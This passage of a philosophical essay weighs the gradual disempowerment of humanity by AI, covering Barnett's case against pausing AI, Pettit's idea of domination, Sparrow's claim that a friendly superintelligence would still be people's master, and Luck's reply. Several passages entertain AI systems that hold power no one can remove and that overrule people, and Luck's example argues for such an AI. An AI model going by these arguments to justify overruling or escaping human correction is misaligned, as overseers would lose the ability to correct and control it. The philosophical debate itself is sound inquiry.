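Keeping influence as insurance has drawbacks, though, and people might misuse it. Barnett points to factory farming as evidence that humans are not especially kind rulers. Lukas Gloor suggested to him that a pause to learn how to make AI systems cooperative would be worthwhile even if they matter as much as people. Barnett answered that delaying medical progress by a decade could contribute to about a billion early deaths, and that enforcing a pause would take extensive surveillance and coercion. (About 600 million people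 die in a decade at current rates, so his figure looks high even if AI could prevent every death.) He weighs keeping control a little longer against other people's welfare, as a welfarist would.

The second version, in which choosing is valuable in itself, is harder to settle. In one hypothetical world, humanity debates for years and votes to explore the nearby stars. In another, AI systems make the same decision and people go along just as happily. If the lives in both worlds go equally well, a welfarist has to say that neither world is better.

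But whether the lives go equally well depends on what welfare is. If it consists of pleasant experience, they do. If it consists of getting what one wants, people who wanted humanity to govern itself are worse off in the second world, however comfortable they are. Some philosophers also count autonomy as part of a good life whether or not anyone enjoys or wants it.

This is awkward for Barnett, who leans towards the view that preferences are what count. He could point out that aristocrats wanted to go on ruling, and that hardly anyone thinks their disappointment justified keeping everybody else out of politics. This comparison may give us a good reason to share power with AI systems whose preferences matter. But it depends on AI systems' gains outweighing people's loss, so some people would still have lost something.

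### A kind master

Losing influence might also be bad because it leaves people at somebody else's mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices without having to take account of what they see as their interests. (Bales draws on this work in using "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people.) In one of Pettit's examples, a rider lets a horse wander where it likes, but the horse is not free because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

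Sparrow (2023) applies this idea to superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have since studied how to make such machines kind. Sparrow objects that people kept by kind machines would still be pets.

Sparrow does not think people would be free just because an AI asked what they wanted before it acted. Citizens' final check on a government is that they can remove it if it ignores them, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it. Even a machine that had no wish to harm people could do so if it changed its mind, so Sparrow thinks people would be free only if it was unable to act against their interests. Bales mentions a possible solution, in which AI systems set up institutions that limit what any of them can do to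 people. Each system would then be under some control, though people would still depend on the systems as a group to maintain those institutions.

Domination covers only part of relative disempowerment, because people who have lost their influence over an economy that no one controls have no master.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, because an all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could remove God from power. Luck also describes a future in which a decadent humanity sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that can overrule people would stop them, and having such an AI seems better than having one that can't. Parents also have unchecked power over their children in many matters, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that removing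 all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to step in for the right reasons.

These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but not that it is harmless. The humans in Luck's story lose some freedom for the sake of the aliens. Luck accepts that a friendly AI might reduce people's freedom and is not confident that it would use its power well.

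A welfarist can reply more directly that domination is bad because of what it usually does to people. Sparrow describes how people who depend on a master have to flatter it and worry about its moods, and how they struggle to make plans. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and those who fail it are probably unhappy as well as unfree. If an AI were so reliable that nobody ever thought about its power, a welfarist would say the harm was gone.

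Suppose two wards live as comfortably as the rich man's ward described earlier, and their trustees are always kind. A court supervises the first ward's trustees, but the second ward's trustees can do as they please. On Pettit's view, the second ward is less free throughout. A welfarist would say that the two lives went equally well.

Before either life began, however, a welfarist would choose the life of the ward with the court, because unsupervised trustees might turn cruel. If they have a 1% chance of doing so each year, the chance that they do so at some point is about 40% over 50 years and 87% over 200. Real masters have seldom been reliably kind, so it is hard to tell how much of people's dislike of domination is a sensible fear of later mistreatment.

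### When only welfare matters

People who care only about welfare and do not count having a say as part of it can set aside the relative version of the gradual disempowerment argument. On their view, a fall in humanity's share of influence to 1% would not by itself be bad.

The claim that influence protects welfare still needs an answer. It is a prediction, so a theory of value can't settle it, and neither can a few decades in which people do well. British peers were still rich in 1911, when the House of Lords lost its veto over most bills. Barnett relies on the law to protect people's lives and property, but the law may not protect them once people have no influence over it.

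People who think having a say is valuable in itself can object to losing it even if they do not expect to become poor. Higher incomes might compensate them for the loss, as higher pay can compensate someone for giving up their independence, but whether the exchange is worth it is a moral question that cannot be answered by measuring living standards.
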